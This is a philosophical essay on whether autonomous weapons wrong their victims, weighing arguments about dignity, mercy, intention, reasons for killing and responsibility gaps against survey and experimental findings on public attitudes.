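Heyns treats the loss of mercy as a violation of dignity, because the victim can no longer appeal to the enemy's humanity. Leveringhaus says his own argument doesn't depend on dignity. This makes it easier to outweigh, because many moral theories forbid violating one person's dignity to save others. He accepts that saving enough lives could justify replacing soldiers with machines, but he thinks the gain would have to be large.

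He also acknowledges that distance made mercy harder even before autonomous weapons. A bomber pilot cannot see a frightened face from 15,000 feet. But the pilot still has to decide whether to press the button, and an autonomous weapon removes even that decision.

Zając thinks most of the intuitions behind the dignity arguments are really about mercy. He considers the argument from mercy the only one of them that doesn't reduce to a different argument, but he finds it far too weak to justify a ban. His main objection is that mercy to an enemy usually puts someone else at risk. When Confederate forces were leaving Richmond, General Ulysses Grant chose not to fire his artillery at men fleeing across a bridge. He expected to capture them soon, but his troops had to fight them again during the following week, and he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas.

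Grant at least knew the wider military situation and had the authority to put his troops at risk. Ordinary soldiers usually lack that knowledge and authority, so Zając suspects that when they are fighting for a just cause, their acts of mercy do more harm than good on average.

Zając takes child soldiers more seriously. Paul Scharre, the defence analyst, has described how his small unit met a child of about six whom the Taliban were using as a spotter. The soldiers refused to consider killing the child, even though this could have exposed them to attack. Zając admits that a machine might not spare such a child unless someone had programmed or ordered it to. But he argues that commanders could give machines stricter rules in places where child soldiers are likely, and that a machine could take more risks to capture people because it has no life to protect.

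Zając is right that combatants have no established right to mercy, and Saxton says that mercy goes beyond what morality requires in war. But people can lose something valuable even if they had no right to it. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, but he would have reason to complain if the government abolished pardons. Similarly, the insurgents in the hut lose a small chance of survival when the commander replaces the pilot with a program.

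How much victims lose depends on how often pilots show mercy and whether a program could imitate it. The same freedom that lets a soldier spare an enemy also lets him kill out of rage, and Saxton points out that machines do not panic or seek revenge. If machines spared more people overall, the practical case for human mercy would be weak. One could still argue that it is better to be at the mercy of someone who *could* feel pity, even if he is less likely to spare you. Many people may feel this, but it is hard to say why it should comfort the victim.

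### A drone with a switch

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises a different problem in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge). He expects armed forces to prefer drones that can be switched between choosing targets autonomously and being controlled by a remote operator. When such a drone kills someone, an observer usually won't be able to tell which setting it was on, and only the person who controls the switch will know.

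Suppose the drone that attacked the hut had a switch of this kind. The farmer's family sees the same drone and the same missile whatever the setting. If machine killing violates dignity, they would have to say that they cannot tell whether the attack violated the farmer's dignity.

Baker doesn't claim that this refutes the dignity argument. A peeping Tom who is never caught has still violated his victim's privacy. A jury that convicts a guilty man without listening to his defence has wronged him, even if he never finds out and a fair trial would have reached the same verdict. So a wrong doesn't have to be detectable, and it can lie entirely in how people make a decision.

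The dignity argument still has to establish that a commander owes an insurgent, or the farmer, individual consideration by a human being before the missile hits. The jury wrongs the man because it owes him a hearing, but it is much less clear that a commander has a similar duty. The laws of war require care in choosing targets, but they have long allowed soldiers to shell positions without considering each person there. People who think such consideration is always owed will find both the mortar and the program troubling, while those who don't will see nothing wrong with the switch.

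Baker worries that, in practice, an invisible wrong is a poor basis for rules of war. Those rules mostly aim to reduce physical suffering, and he thinks states are more likely to obey rules that reflect how they really fight. He notes that China's written submissions to the UN experts included essentially every major objection to autonomous weapons except dignity.

Yet the ethics of war already depends on facts that bystanders cannot see. Leveringhaus contrasts a man who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender with one who bombs a munitions factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The explosions might look alike from the ground, but most people judge the two acts very differently. The switch makes a rule harder to enforce, but not meaningless. Investigators can look for orders and witnesses to establish what a bomber intended, and they could also look for records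 of a drone's settings.

### Restriction instead of a ban

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) accepts that machine killing may involve an invisible wrong but argues that preventing worse wrongs can matter more. He describes a university that has bought a derelict building full of disease-carrying vermin. Most people would be happy to let an autonomous robot exterminate the vermin, but many would object to a robot choosing which humans to kill, even if it was as accurate as a person. Kahn takes this reaction seriously because using the machine might express contempt for its human victims by treating them like vermin.

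But he thinks dignity can also count in favour of the machine. He proposes a basic standard for respecting dignity in a just war. Soldiers must attack only when militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from non-combatants, never target non-combatants, and minimise incidental harm to them. A machine meets this standard if it acts as a responsible soldier would, whatever goes on inside it.

Kahn tests the idea with an officer who needs to capture a position. In his first case, the only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians, while an advanced autonomous weapon would distinguish civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon. In the second case, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale attacks on the dignity of other civilians, and he thinks the officer *must* use it. In the third, the officer also has well-behaved soldiers,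 but the machine is even better at sparing civilians. Kahn thinks the officer should still use the machine unless there is a strong reason not to.

He calls this position "Weak Restrictionism". Unlike a ban, it forbids autonomous weapons only in some circumstances. To defend it, he distinguishes violations of basic dignity, which seriously damage people's ability to direct their own lives, from less serious violations of dignity. It is probably a violation of basic dignity to fail to protect civilians when one could, but probably not to express contempt for enemy soldiers, because the contempt itself doesn't damage their ability to direct their lives. When it isn't possible to prevent both kinds of violation, preventing the basic one takes priority.

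Supporters of a ban can reject this ranking. Slavery and torture are Kahn's own examples of violations of basic dignity, and they are terrible partly because they express contempt. He also says he states the priority of basic dignity "rather dogmatically". Still, it's hard to justify the farmer's death to his family on the grounds that a more accurate machine would have insulted the insurgents.

Kahn's examples depend on machines that did not exist when he wrote in 2022. He thought then that there were few if any contexts in which an autonomous weapon would consistently distinguish targets better than well-trained soldiers, yet he concludes that dignity requires more research into such weapons. This goes too far because, although the possibility that a weapon could protect civilians is a reason to develop it, the armies that get it may also use it in ways that Kahn would forbid.

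His ranking resembles the choices Americans made in the drone experiment, where most chose the program once it was safer for civilians. But those choices don't show that the participants were thinking about dignity.

### Does dignity explain what people feel?

In the larger survey by Rosendorf and colleagues, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a pilot and being killed by a program, but 41% thought killing by a program was less ethical. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least some people must see an ethical difference but no difference in dignity. If they understood the question about dignity as philosophers do, dignity cannot be the reason for their objection.

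They may not have understood it that way. Most people probably think of a dignified death as a peaceful one, and a missile strike is not peaceful. Someone who thinks both deaths are equally undignified would say there is no difference, as Saxton does about machine guns. She might still believe that the program fails to give the victim the consideration a human being deserves.

People can care about human worth without using the word "dignity". Baker quotes Remy Debes, the editor of a history of dignity, who says that the English word rarely meant the inherent worth of human beings before the twentieth century. It hardly appears in that sense in the abolitionists' speeches and pamphlets, even though they condemned slavery passionately.

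So it is more telling that nobody in the main drone experiment complained that machines treat people as objects, since that complaint doesn't require any philosophical vocabulary. Some participants mentioned compassion or a human's ability to hold fire, which suggests that the mercy argument is closer to what ordinary people feel than the argument about objects. But a soldier's ability to hold fire also protects civilians, so these comments may partly reflect worry about mistakes.

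Other surveys leave the question open. Jungherr and colleagues think the lower support for lethal uses of AI shows that the public responds to the moral dimension of lethal force, even when people don't reject military AI in general. This response could reflect a concern for dignity, but it could also reflect a fear of fatal mistakes or a desire for someone to blame.

Concern for dignity could also explain why people dislike machines making decisions about parole and surgery, even though nobody is trying to kill the prisoner or the patient. Sharkey reports that Heyns thinks replacing human judgment with machines undermines dignity in non-lethal decisions too. If Heyns is right, a prisoner could also complain that a program had treated him as a data point. But a concern that broad would not explain why killing in particular should be reserved for humans.

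A better test would describe the victims in different ways and vary whether a human or a machine chooses them. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes a similar experiment. Lushenko distinguishes two ways of making people seem less than human. Animalistic dehumanization likens them to animals and arouses contempt or disgust, while mechanistic dehumanization likens them to objects or data and produces indifference. Heyns's phrase "pests or objects" covers both.

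Lushenko and his co-authors showed a representative sample of Americans different descriptions or images of the targets of US drone strikes, and varied whether an operator or a machine made the decision. They planned the analysis in advance and also ran the survey in Israel to see whether the war in Gaza affected the answers. In November 2025, Lushenko said he expected that images making targets look like objects might affect support more than words likening them to animals. He gave no results, so the experiment does not yet provide evidence on whether dehumanization explains people's aversion to machines deciding to kill.

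In earlier studies, Lushenko and his colleagues varied the target's skin colour, location, sex, gender role and race. Support for American drone strikes was highest in the control groups, where they had not varied these features. Lushenko infers that support may depend on how much people know about a target, or on how human the target seems. Another possible explanation is that people who know little about a target imagine someone more dangerous.

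Campaigners say that autonomous weapons are wrong because they reduce people to data points. In a new experiment, Lushenko is investigating whether seeing people in that way makes the public more willing to support killing them. The campaigners could be right even if it does. Someone who sees only a shape on a screen may not object to a program choosing it as a target, but may be horrified to learn that the shape is a farmer. If so, the public might object least when the victims' dignity is most at risk, and a lack of outrage would be weak evidence that no one had been wronged.

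## Is it worse to be killed when no one intends your death?

When the program picks out the hut, nobody decides to kill those five insurgents in particular. The commander decided only that the drone should attack insurgents near the village. A pilot would have looked at the hut and decided to kill the people inside it. Some philosophers think the lack of such a decision makes the program's strike worse, and not only because the victims lose a chance of mercy.

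The complaint fits the insurgents better than the farmer. Neither the pilot nor the commander wants the farmer dead, so nobody intends his death in either strike. His family could say that a pilot might have noticed him and judged whether the attack was worth his life, but that is a complaint about lack of care, which they could also make against a careless pilot.

### Hostility as a personal relation

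In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) tried to explain why some ways of fighting are wrong even when they would prevent greater harm. He wrote it during the Vietnam War, when American officials defended the killing of villagers as a military necessity. He distinguished utilitarians, who care first about what will happen, from absolutists, who care first about what they are doing. Absolutists still try to bring about good results, but will not murder anyone to do so.

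Nagel argues that hostility is a relation between people and must suit the person it is aimed at. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you can argue about the fare, but mocking his accent or flattening his tyre has nothing to do with the quarrel. Nagel applies the same idea to killing. You can machine-gun a man who is throwing grenades at you and still treat him as a human being, because you are responding to the threat he poses. If you shot his wife and children to distract him, you would be using them as a means, even if it stopped him just as well.

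Nagel also suggests, tentatively, that an attacker should be able to justify the attack to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could tell his enemy, "It's either you or me." But nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn so that their government would have a reason to surrender. Nagel thinks an attack becomes a "purely bureaucratic operation" when nothing about the victim justifies it.

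Nagel used that phrase for people who attack one person to get at another, or who take the easiest path to some goal. A drone that attacks insurgents because they are insurgents does neither, so the phrase doesn't fit its targeting program, though it might seem to. The drone's commander could tell one of them, "I sent it to kill the fighters here, and you were one of them." This is colder than "It's either you or me", but a pilot at a distant base couldn't honestly say "It's either you or me" either.

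### A relationship between killer and killed

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, uses Nagel's idea against autonomous weapons, arguing that respect for an enemy requires a relationship between the killer and the person killed. On this view, when an attacker distinguishes soldiers from civilians by asking whether a man is a lawful target, he acknowledges that the man may have a right to be left alone, which a program does not do when it labels the man an insurgent. If the program then launches the attack, in a sense nobody has decided whether the man should live, and Sparrow finds this "profoundly disrespectful".

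Sparrow concedes that the argument has full force only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the relationship that matters is between the victims and the officer who sent it. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably has no idea who is there. A soldier who lays a mine can't know whom it will kill, because that depends on who later steps on it. Sparrow doesn't think either kind of ignorance rules out respect for the victims, though he notes that many people are uneasy about these weapons too. He then rests his case for a ban on a different argument, based on social convention.

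Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that Sparrow has misunderstood Nagel. They think Nagel is concerned with why the victim becomes a target. On this reading, attacking a man for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, respects him, but attacking him for his ethnicity or for being in the wrong area does not. A sophisticated weapon could apply that distinction. They also point out that the weapons Nagel condemns, such as napalm and flamethrowers, cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous drone need not do.

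This is a fair reading of most of Nagel's examples. But he also says that what we do to people should show an attitude towards them, and a program has no attitudes. Sparrow could therefore accept that the drone killed the right men and still ask whose attitude the strike showed. The obvious answer is that it showed the commander's, in which case the drone is again a tool that the commander used.

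### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that soldiers should kill for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot do so even if its decisions are as good as a human's. Their argument doesn't depend on a relationship between killer and victim.

As Skerker and colleagues explain it, acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. A program can fire at the hut when there are insurgents inside, but on this view it doesn't fire *because* they are insurgents, any more than a thermostat turns on the heating because people are cold. The demand for good reasons is old. Augustine and Aquinas, who shaped Christian thinking about just war, cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct.

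Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a killer's reasons matter even if he never breaks a rule. Their examples are a racist soldier and a sociopath who feels nothing when he kills. The racist soldier might enlist because he hates people of a certain race and wants to kill them, yet shoot only armed enemies and obey every rule. Most people would still not want him in their army.

The case of the racist soldier helps separate two explanations of why people object to machines deciding to kill. The soldier intends his victim's death, so if people object to machines only because nobody intends the death, they should have no similar objection to him. If they object because the killer has no good reason, they should object to both, and perhaps more strongly to the racist. None of the experiments described so far included a human who killed a lawful target for a bad reason.

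Skerker and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original argument, admit that it "cuts both ways", since a machine that can't act for good reasons can't act for bad ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to send a machine that can't act for the wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable in this respect.

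That reply works against anyone who compares machines with an idealised army. It is less convincing about the pilot at the distant base, who may have ordinary reasons for firing, such as his orders and his belief that the men in the hut will kill people if he leaves them alone. If he is more typical than the racist, his reasons still count for something, though perhaps not much. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a machine's advantages could outweigh its lack of reasons, for example if it made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects their argument as unsound.

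A bigger difficulty is that the commander has as good a reason as the pilot. He sends the drone because insurgents are training near the village. The argument therefore works only if choosing the individual victims requires a reason beyond the one for sending the weapon.

The argument also counts against machines that nobody designs to kill. If a machine shouldn't make grave decisions because it has no reasons, a driverless car shouldn't choose between hitting a cyclist and hitting a pedestrian. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser see this problem and want to avoid condemning driverless cars. They say most people feel no moral aversion to such cars.

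Bigman and Gray's experiments suggest otherwise, at least when the car has to make life-and-death choices. Their participants thought it much less permissible for a machine than for a human to make such choices, or to decide on parole. This supports the argument from reasons as an account of what people feel, because all these machines would lack reasons. The result is harder to explain by the absence of someone who intends to kill, since people also preferred a surgeon to a computer, and the surgeon doesn't intend a child's death.

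### An agent or a tool?

All these arguments face the same dilemma. If the weapon is an agent that can form its own intentions, then the weapon intended the victim's death. If it is only a tool, then the commander intended to kill and used the weapon to do it, just as a sniper uses a rifle. Either way, it seems false that no one intended the death.

Skerker and colleagues agree that a simple autonomous weapon is only a means by which a person kills, but they object to advanced machines that could follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers. A critic might say that a machine this capable must be a moral agent, since it would have to weigh civilian lives against military gain.

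They reply that soldiers break the rules because of three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes a factual mistake if he takes a camera for a gun. He makes a moral mistake if he knows all the facts but gives too little weight to a civilian's life. He makes a practical mistake if he judges everything correctly but reacts too slowly and hits the wrong person. A machine with better sensors and faster reactions could make so few factual and practical mistakes that it obeyed the rules better than soldiers overall, without any moral understanding. Such a machine would be capable enough to take over the commander's choice of victims, but it would not be a moral agent.

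Sparrow also thinks a machine could have enough agency, or something like it, to interrupt the link between the commander and the victim. He adds that the more supporters of autonomous weapons praise the weapons' ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to describe them as mere tools.

This answer is doubtful, because acting through another agent doesn't normally cancel the intention of the person who gave the order. Suppose a gang leader tells a hired killer to shoot any one of the witnesses to a robbery. The killer is a full moral agent who picks the victim himself, but the gang leader still intends a murder. If a full agent doesn't cancel the gang leader's intention, it is hard to see why a partial agent would cancel the commander's.

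The gang leader's case differs from the drone strike in one way: the gang leader chose the witness in particular, whereas the commander intends that some insurgents die but did not choose the ones in the hut in particular. Similarly, a woman can want to buy a dog without having a particular dog in mind. So the most defensible version of the complaint is that someone intended deaths of a certain kind, but no one intended yours in particular.

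Put this way, the complaint applies to older weapons too. The table compares several ways in which an enemy fighter could die.

| How the fighter dies | Does anyone intend to kill fighters? | Does a person choose this fighter? | What settles that he is the one who dies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot fires at his hut | Yes | Yes | The pilot's judgment |
| A program fires at his hut | Yes, the commander does | No | The program's match with a category |
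| A gun crew shells his side's position | Yes | No | Where the shells happen to land |
| A soldier fires at a hillside he thinks is empty | No | No | Chance |
| A rock falls on him | No | No | Chance |

Artillery crews who shell an area don't choose individual victims, and neither does the commander who orders the attack. If machine killing is worse because no one chooses the victim, then shelling should also be worse than a missile that a pilot fires at a chosen person. Leveringhaus used a similar comparison with a mortar to argue against the claim that machine killing violates dignity.

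Nagel would probably regard the shelling as something the crew does to the people it kills. He considers attackers who bomb a village of a hundred people because they believe twenty of them are guerrillas. He says the attackers slaughter the civilians there, even if someone calls those deaths a side effect of aiming at the guerrillas, whereas giving the only dose of a medicine to one of two patients doesn't kill the other. If attackers can slaughter people they never picked out, the commander can likewise kill the men in the hut.

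Someone who objects to machines deciding to kill could answer that a shell doesn't select anyone, while the program does, and that only a person should select people for death. A choice by the wrong party can be worse than chance. For example, someone might accept a lottery for a scarce medicine but be outraged if the hospital let a drug salesman choose who gets it. But the salesman is objectionable because he might favour his customers. The program has no customers to favour, so the objector still has to explain why it is the wrong party to choose.

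Another problem with this answer is that if the objection applies to capable machines but not to crude weapons, the commander could avoid it by shelling the area around the hut, which would probably kill more farmers. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser similarly concede that a mine able to recognise soldiers would raise an objection that an ordinary mine doesn't, because it would choose its victims without good reasons. They say that one has to weigh this objection against the civilian lives that such a mine would spare.

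Critics of autonomous weapons can't dismiss everyone who rejects the objection as a utilitarian, because one can reject it without adding up the lives saved. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend the weapons as permissible using the same non-aggregative view of rights in war that Sparrow assumes in his argument about responsibility.

### Intended harms and accidents

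Another problem is that people in psychological experiments usually think a harm is *worse* when someone intended it. In *Moral contamination*, participants judged someone who had knocked a child to the ground and broken the child's arm. They rated the act as far more immoral if it was intentional, by more than four standard deviations, although the injury was the same.

Intention can affect how large a harm seems. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports a study in which judges, attorneys and a comparison group rated how harmful various actions were, from 1 to 9. The intentional and accidental actions covered the same range of harms, but all three groups rated the intentional ones as more harmful. The gap was wider among the judges and attorneys, because they gave accidental harms lower ratings than the comparison group did.

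In *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants wanted harsher punishment for someone who deliberately harmed an object than for someone who hurt a person by accident. The average punishment ratings were 37 and 21, compared with 55 for deliberately hurting a person.

If a harm seems worse when someone intends it, the program's strike should seem less bad than the pilot's. The insurgents' deaths should seem more like an accident, which people may find sad but rarely outrageous.

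One reply is that the program's strike isn't an accident. The people who caused accidental harm in these studies didn't want to hurt anyone, but the commander sent a drone to kill people, and it did. The experiments compare people who meant harm with people who didn't, so they provide little evidence about someone who means to kill but leaves the choice of victim open.

Another reply is that intention can make a wrong worse and yet be necessary to justify a harmful act. A surgeon is permitted to cut you open because she intends to treat you. A stranger who stumbled and made the same cut with a kitchen knife would be less wicked than a mugger who stabbed you, but he would lack the surgeon's justification. Perhaps a lawful killing in war is likewise permissible partly because someone kills an enemy fighter for being an enemy fighter. The justification would then be missing if no one acted for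 that reason.

If this second reply is right, we would expect people to judge a machine more leniently than a human for a war crime, because the machine has no evil intention, but more harshly for a lawful killing, because it has no good one. The results described earlier fit the prediction about lawful killings better than the one about war crimes. In *AI in the Sky*, participants were more likely to call an approved strike wrong when a machine launched it than when a human pilot did. But Kneer and Christen found no significant difference between how people judged a human and an AI that bombed surrendering soldiers.

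The prediction may have failed there because people attribute intentions to the AI. Kneer and Christen suggest that some participants may have thought it malicious or reckless. Anyone who thought so would believe that the soldiers' killer meant them to die. People may also have judged the machine's approved strike more harshly for other reasons, such as doubt about its place in the chain of command.

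Bigman and Gray's missile story is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people are troubled by a missing intention. Neither Colonel Jones nor CompNet intends the deaths of the four children, but participants thought it much more permissible for Jones to make the decision. They may have been thinking about the attempt to kill the terrorist, which Jones did intend, or equally about judgment or compassion, which matter whether or not anyone intends the deaths.

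A more direct test would have people rate four attacks that kill the same enemy fighters: a pilot picks them out, a program picks them out, a gun crew shells their position, or a soldier hits them by accident. If people are disturbed because nobody chose the victims, they should rate the shelling about as badly as the program's strike. If they rate the shelling about the same as the pilot's strike, something else about the program must disturb them.

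### Falling rocks and trained dogs

When a falling rock kills a hiker, no one intended his death, and nobody thinks the rock wronged him. So a death can't be worse merely because no one intended it. Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur, thought death by algorithm was a new case because people had previously only had to make sense of deaths caused by other humans or by nature.

Haiden (2025) suggests in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* that a machine's decision to kill a person seems abhorrent because a being without consciousness is deciding to kill one that has it. He thinks making the machine better at reasoning would not help. It could reason at length about how to protect human life, and even risk its own destruction to avoid killing anyone, but it would not feel the weight of a decision to kill. He suggests that critics of the weapons want someone to have to live with the decision.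 He doesn't think this shows that such a killing necessarily violates dignity.

Haiden's suggestion explains why a cleverer program might not reassure people. But the rock has no consciousness either, so he has to rely on the idea that the machine decides and the rock doesn't. Many of the experts on self-driving cars who discussed the question denied that a car decides anything, and one compared it to a lion. Lions are also a problem for Haiden, because they are conscious. If an army released lions into an enemy camp, the soldiers there would hardly find this more respectful than being attacked by a drone.

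In both the lion attack and the drone strike, someone released the killer. The hiker's family can't reasonably resent a cliff, but they could resent a man who had pushed the rock. In that case he would be the killer and the rock his tool. The drone is like a pushed rock because someone wanted people to die, and like a lion because its sender doesn't control whom it attacks. The death doesn't feel like a natural disaster because there is someone to resent, but that doesn't yet explain why the victims should resent the sender more than they would resent a pilot.

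### Permission to kill

Skerker and colleagues try to supply that explanation. They start from the view that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to attack each other, as long as they follow the rules. By taking on the role, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who give up the same right in return. Skerker and colleagues treat this exchange as a contract that explains what soldiers may do, though soldiers don't literally agree to it. They compare it to the permission people give police officers to do things that would otherwise violate their rights.

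Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers can give this permission only to someone capable of having duties, who must understand that other people's lives matter and be able to judge when to hold back. They think we understand the value of other lives through our own projects and mortality, and that a machine has neither. Even a sociopath is better able to understand that value, in their view, because he at least values his own life.

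On this account, the commander can't transfer his permission to a machine. A client who lets an accountant see her finances hasn't allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive can't hand his business negotiations to his seven-year-old daughter. A soldier wounded by a human enemy who followed the rules has no good reason to resent him, but a soldier wounded by a machine could resent the officer who deployed it, because that officer broke the contract. Skerker and colleagues think an army would also wrong its enemies if it sent children, trained dogs or sadistic killers against them. An officer who fires a missile from a submarine doesn't break the contract, however far away his victims are, because he chooses the target and can understand what he is doing.

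This answers Zając's demand that critics say who is wronged and how. It also explains why the victims might resent a commander who sends a drone more than one who sends a pilot. But it works only if sending the drone counts as passing the permission on. If the commander is using his own permission through a complicated weapon, he hasn't broken the contract. The argument therefore faces the same dilemma about agents and tools, and the answer that advanced machines fall somewhere between the two is no more secure here than before.

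Many philosophers also reject the premise that soldiers fighting an unjust war have the same right to kill as their opponents. Skerker and colleagues don't try to prove that premise, because they mainly want to explain why people find machine killing grotesque. People who believe in the contract could feel the aversion even if they are mistaken. One of the three admits to finding being killed by a robot no more horrible than being killed by a terrorist.

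Some evidence supports the contract as a psychological explanation. Carpenter found the strongest opposition to autonomous weapons among active-duty troops, who are most likely to think of war as a contest between soldiers with equal rights. But her sample contained few of them, and they might also have been worried about malfunctions or their jobs.

Other results don't fit the contract explanation well. The contract covers insurgents only if they wear uniforms, carry their weapons openly and follow the laws of war, so it excludes terrorists. People thinking of the contract should therefore mind less when a machine kills terrorists than when it kills an enemy state's soldiers. But in the four-country experiment reported by Peace Research Center Prague, support for autonomous weapons didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of enemy. Bigman and Gray's participants strongly preferred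 the colonel to the computer even though the target was a terrorist.

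## Do people object because no one could be held responsible?

The farmer's family may care more about who is held responsible for his death than about whether anyone intended it. They can demand a trial if a pilot fired carelessly, but if a program picked the hut, they may find that nobody deserves the blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers whether this is why many people find the military use of such machines terrifying and odious.

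The idea of a responsibility gap comes from a 2004 essay by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn. Kneer and Christen trace his argument to the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. A driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. A machine that learns changes its behaviour over time in ways its designers, owners and users find hard to predict. Because they have only limited control over it, they may be blameless when it does harm, and blaming the machine seems to make little sense.

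### Three candidates for blame

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, the case Kneer and Christen later used in their experiment. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that killing them would frighten other enemy troops. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

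The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly, an autonomous machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

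Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders shelling accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this reasoning might also apply to a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons for their ability to choose targets well. The more the choice belongs to the machine, the less fair it is to punish an officer whose orders did not determine it.

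The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and he assumes that punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer. An army could destroy the aircraft, but this would not make it suffer in a way that would matter to a grieving relative. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier.

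Sparrow's last premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. One reason is respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why the killing happened. The other reason is practical, since nobody can enforce the laws of war without someone to prosecute. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

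This argument applies to fewer weapons than people object to. Sparrow thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons, and that the problem would arise only as machines became more independent. Yet most participants in *Algorithmic Aversion?* rejected a drone that simply ran a computer program, and many said this was because the technology was too crude. By Sparrow's reasoning, someone who thinks the program is crude should have no trouble blaming the commander who relied on it.

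### The wish to punish someone

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that when something causes harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment. He expects robots to cause more harm as they take on more work, but often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment for it. People will then want retribution and find no proper target.

He offers three kinds of evidence that people want retribution. People tend to see an agent behind events even where there is none. All human societies punish, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. People also tend to match the punishment to the offender's blameworthiness, even when they say they favour deterrence. In a draft of their paper, Kneer and Christen call this evidence mixed, because the psychologist Fiery Cushman and others have produced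 a lot of data that support "pro-social" accounts of punishment instead. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether we should trust the retributive intuitions at all.

Danaher thinks it is fairly easy to compensate victims, through strict liability or an insurance fund. But money does not satisfy a desire for retribution. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not content with fines for the banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer. Even if a robot's designers deserve some blame, the team may be so large that each member's share is far too small to match the harm.

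Danaher sets military cases aside and does not object to robots. He predicts how people will feel after a harm, whereas people object to machine killing beforehand. His prediction can explain their objection only if they foresee an unlawful death and a failed search for someone to punish, and reject the weapon for that reason. Some people may think that far ahead, but a quick choice between two drones is little evidence that they do.

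### Blaming the commander for the risk

Kneer and Christen report that philosophers including Himmelreich, Burri and Königs have questioned whether responsibility gaps exist. One reason for doubt is that a commander can be to blame for knowingly taking a risk, even if he cannot control what the machine does next.

Simpson and Müller support this point with one of Sparrow's own comparisons. Sparrow thinks that child soldiers are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear the blame themselves. Simpson and Müller reply that when children in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, kill people, the responsibility clearly lies with its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm the children. Similarly, they argue, it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. They conclude that the people who deploy a nearly autonomous robot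 are responsible for its unjust killings.

Simpson and Müller accept that gaps in responsibility exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a British toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But no adult had armed the boys and sent them out to kill, as people do with autonomous weapons.

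This reply works well when the commander knew that his machine might bomb surrendering soldiers, but it is weaker when he had every reason to trust the machine. If it had spared surrendering soldiers in thousands of realistic tests, he would have taken a small and reasonable risk by using it, and any blame he deserved would be slight compared with the gravity of a massacre.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but they suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machine does. What they call "blank check" responsibility might even meet Sparrow's condition, because he asks only that someone accepts responsibility or can be held responsible. But it would not satisfy a family that wants the guilty punished, just as a father could not satisfy them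 by offering to serve his son's prison sentence.

### When nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but that this can be acceptable. They compare the weapons to a bridge built to a sensible standard. If it collapses after rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300 years, the deaths are nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have taken resources needed elsewhere. Similarly, a weapon might meet a justified standard of reliability and still attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

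They do not mean that a weapon is acceptable whenever it lowers the total number of deaths. To explain why, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 40.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
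| Protect most people by endangering a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | No risk for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

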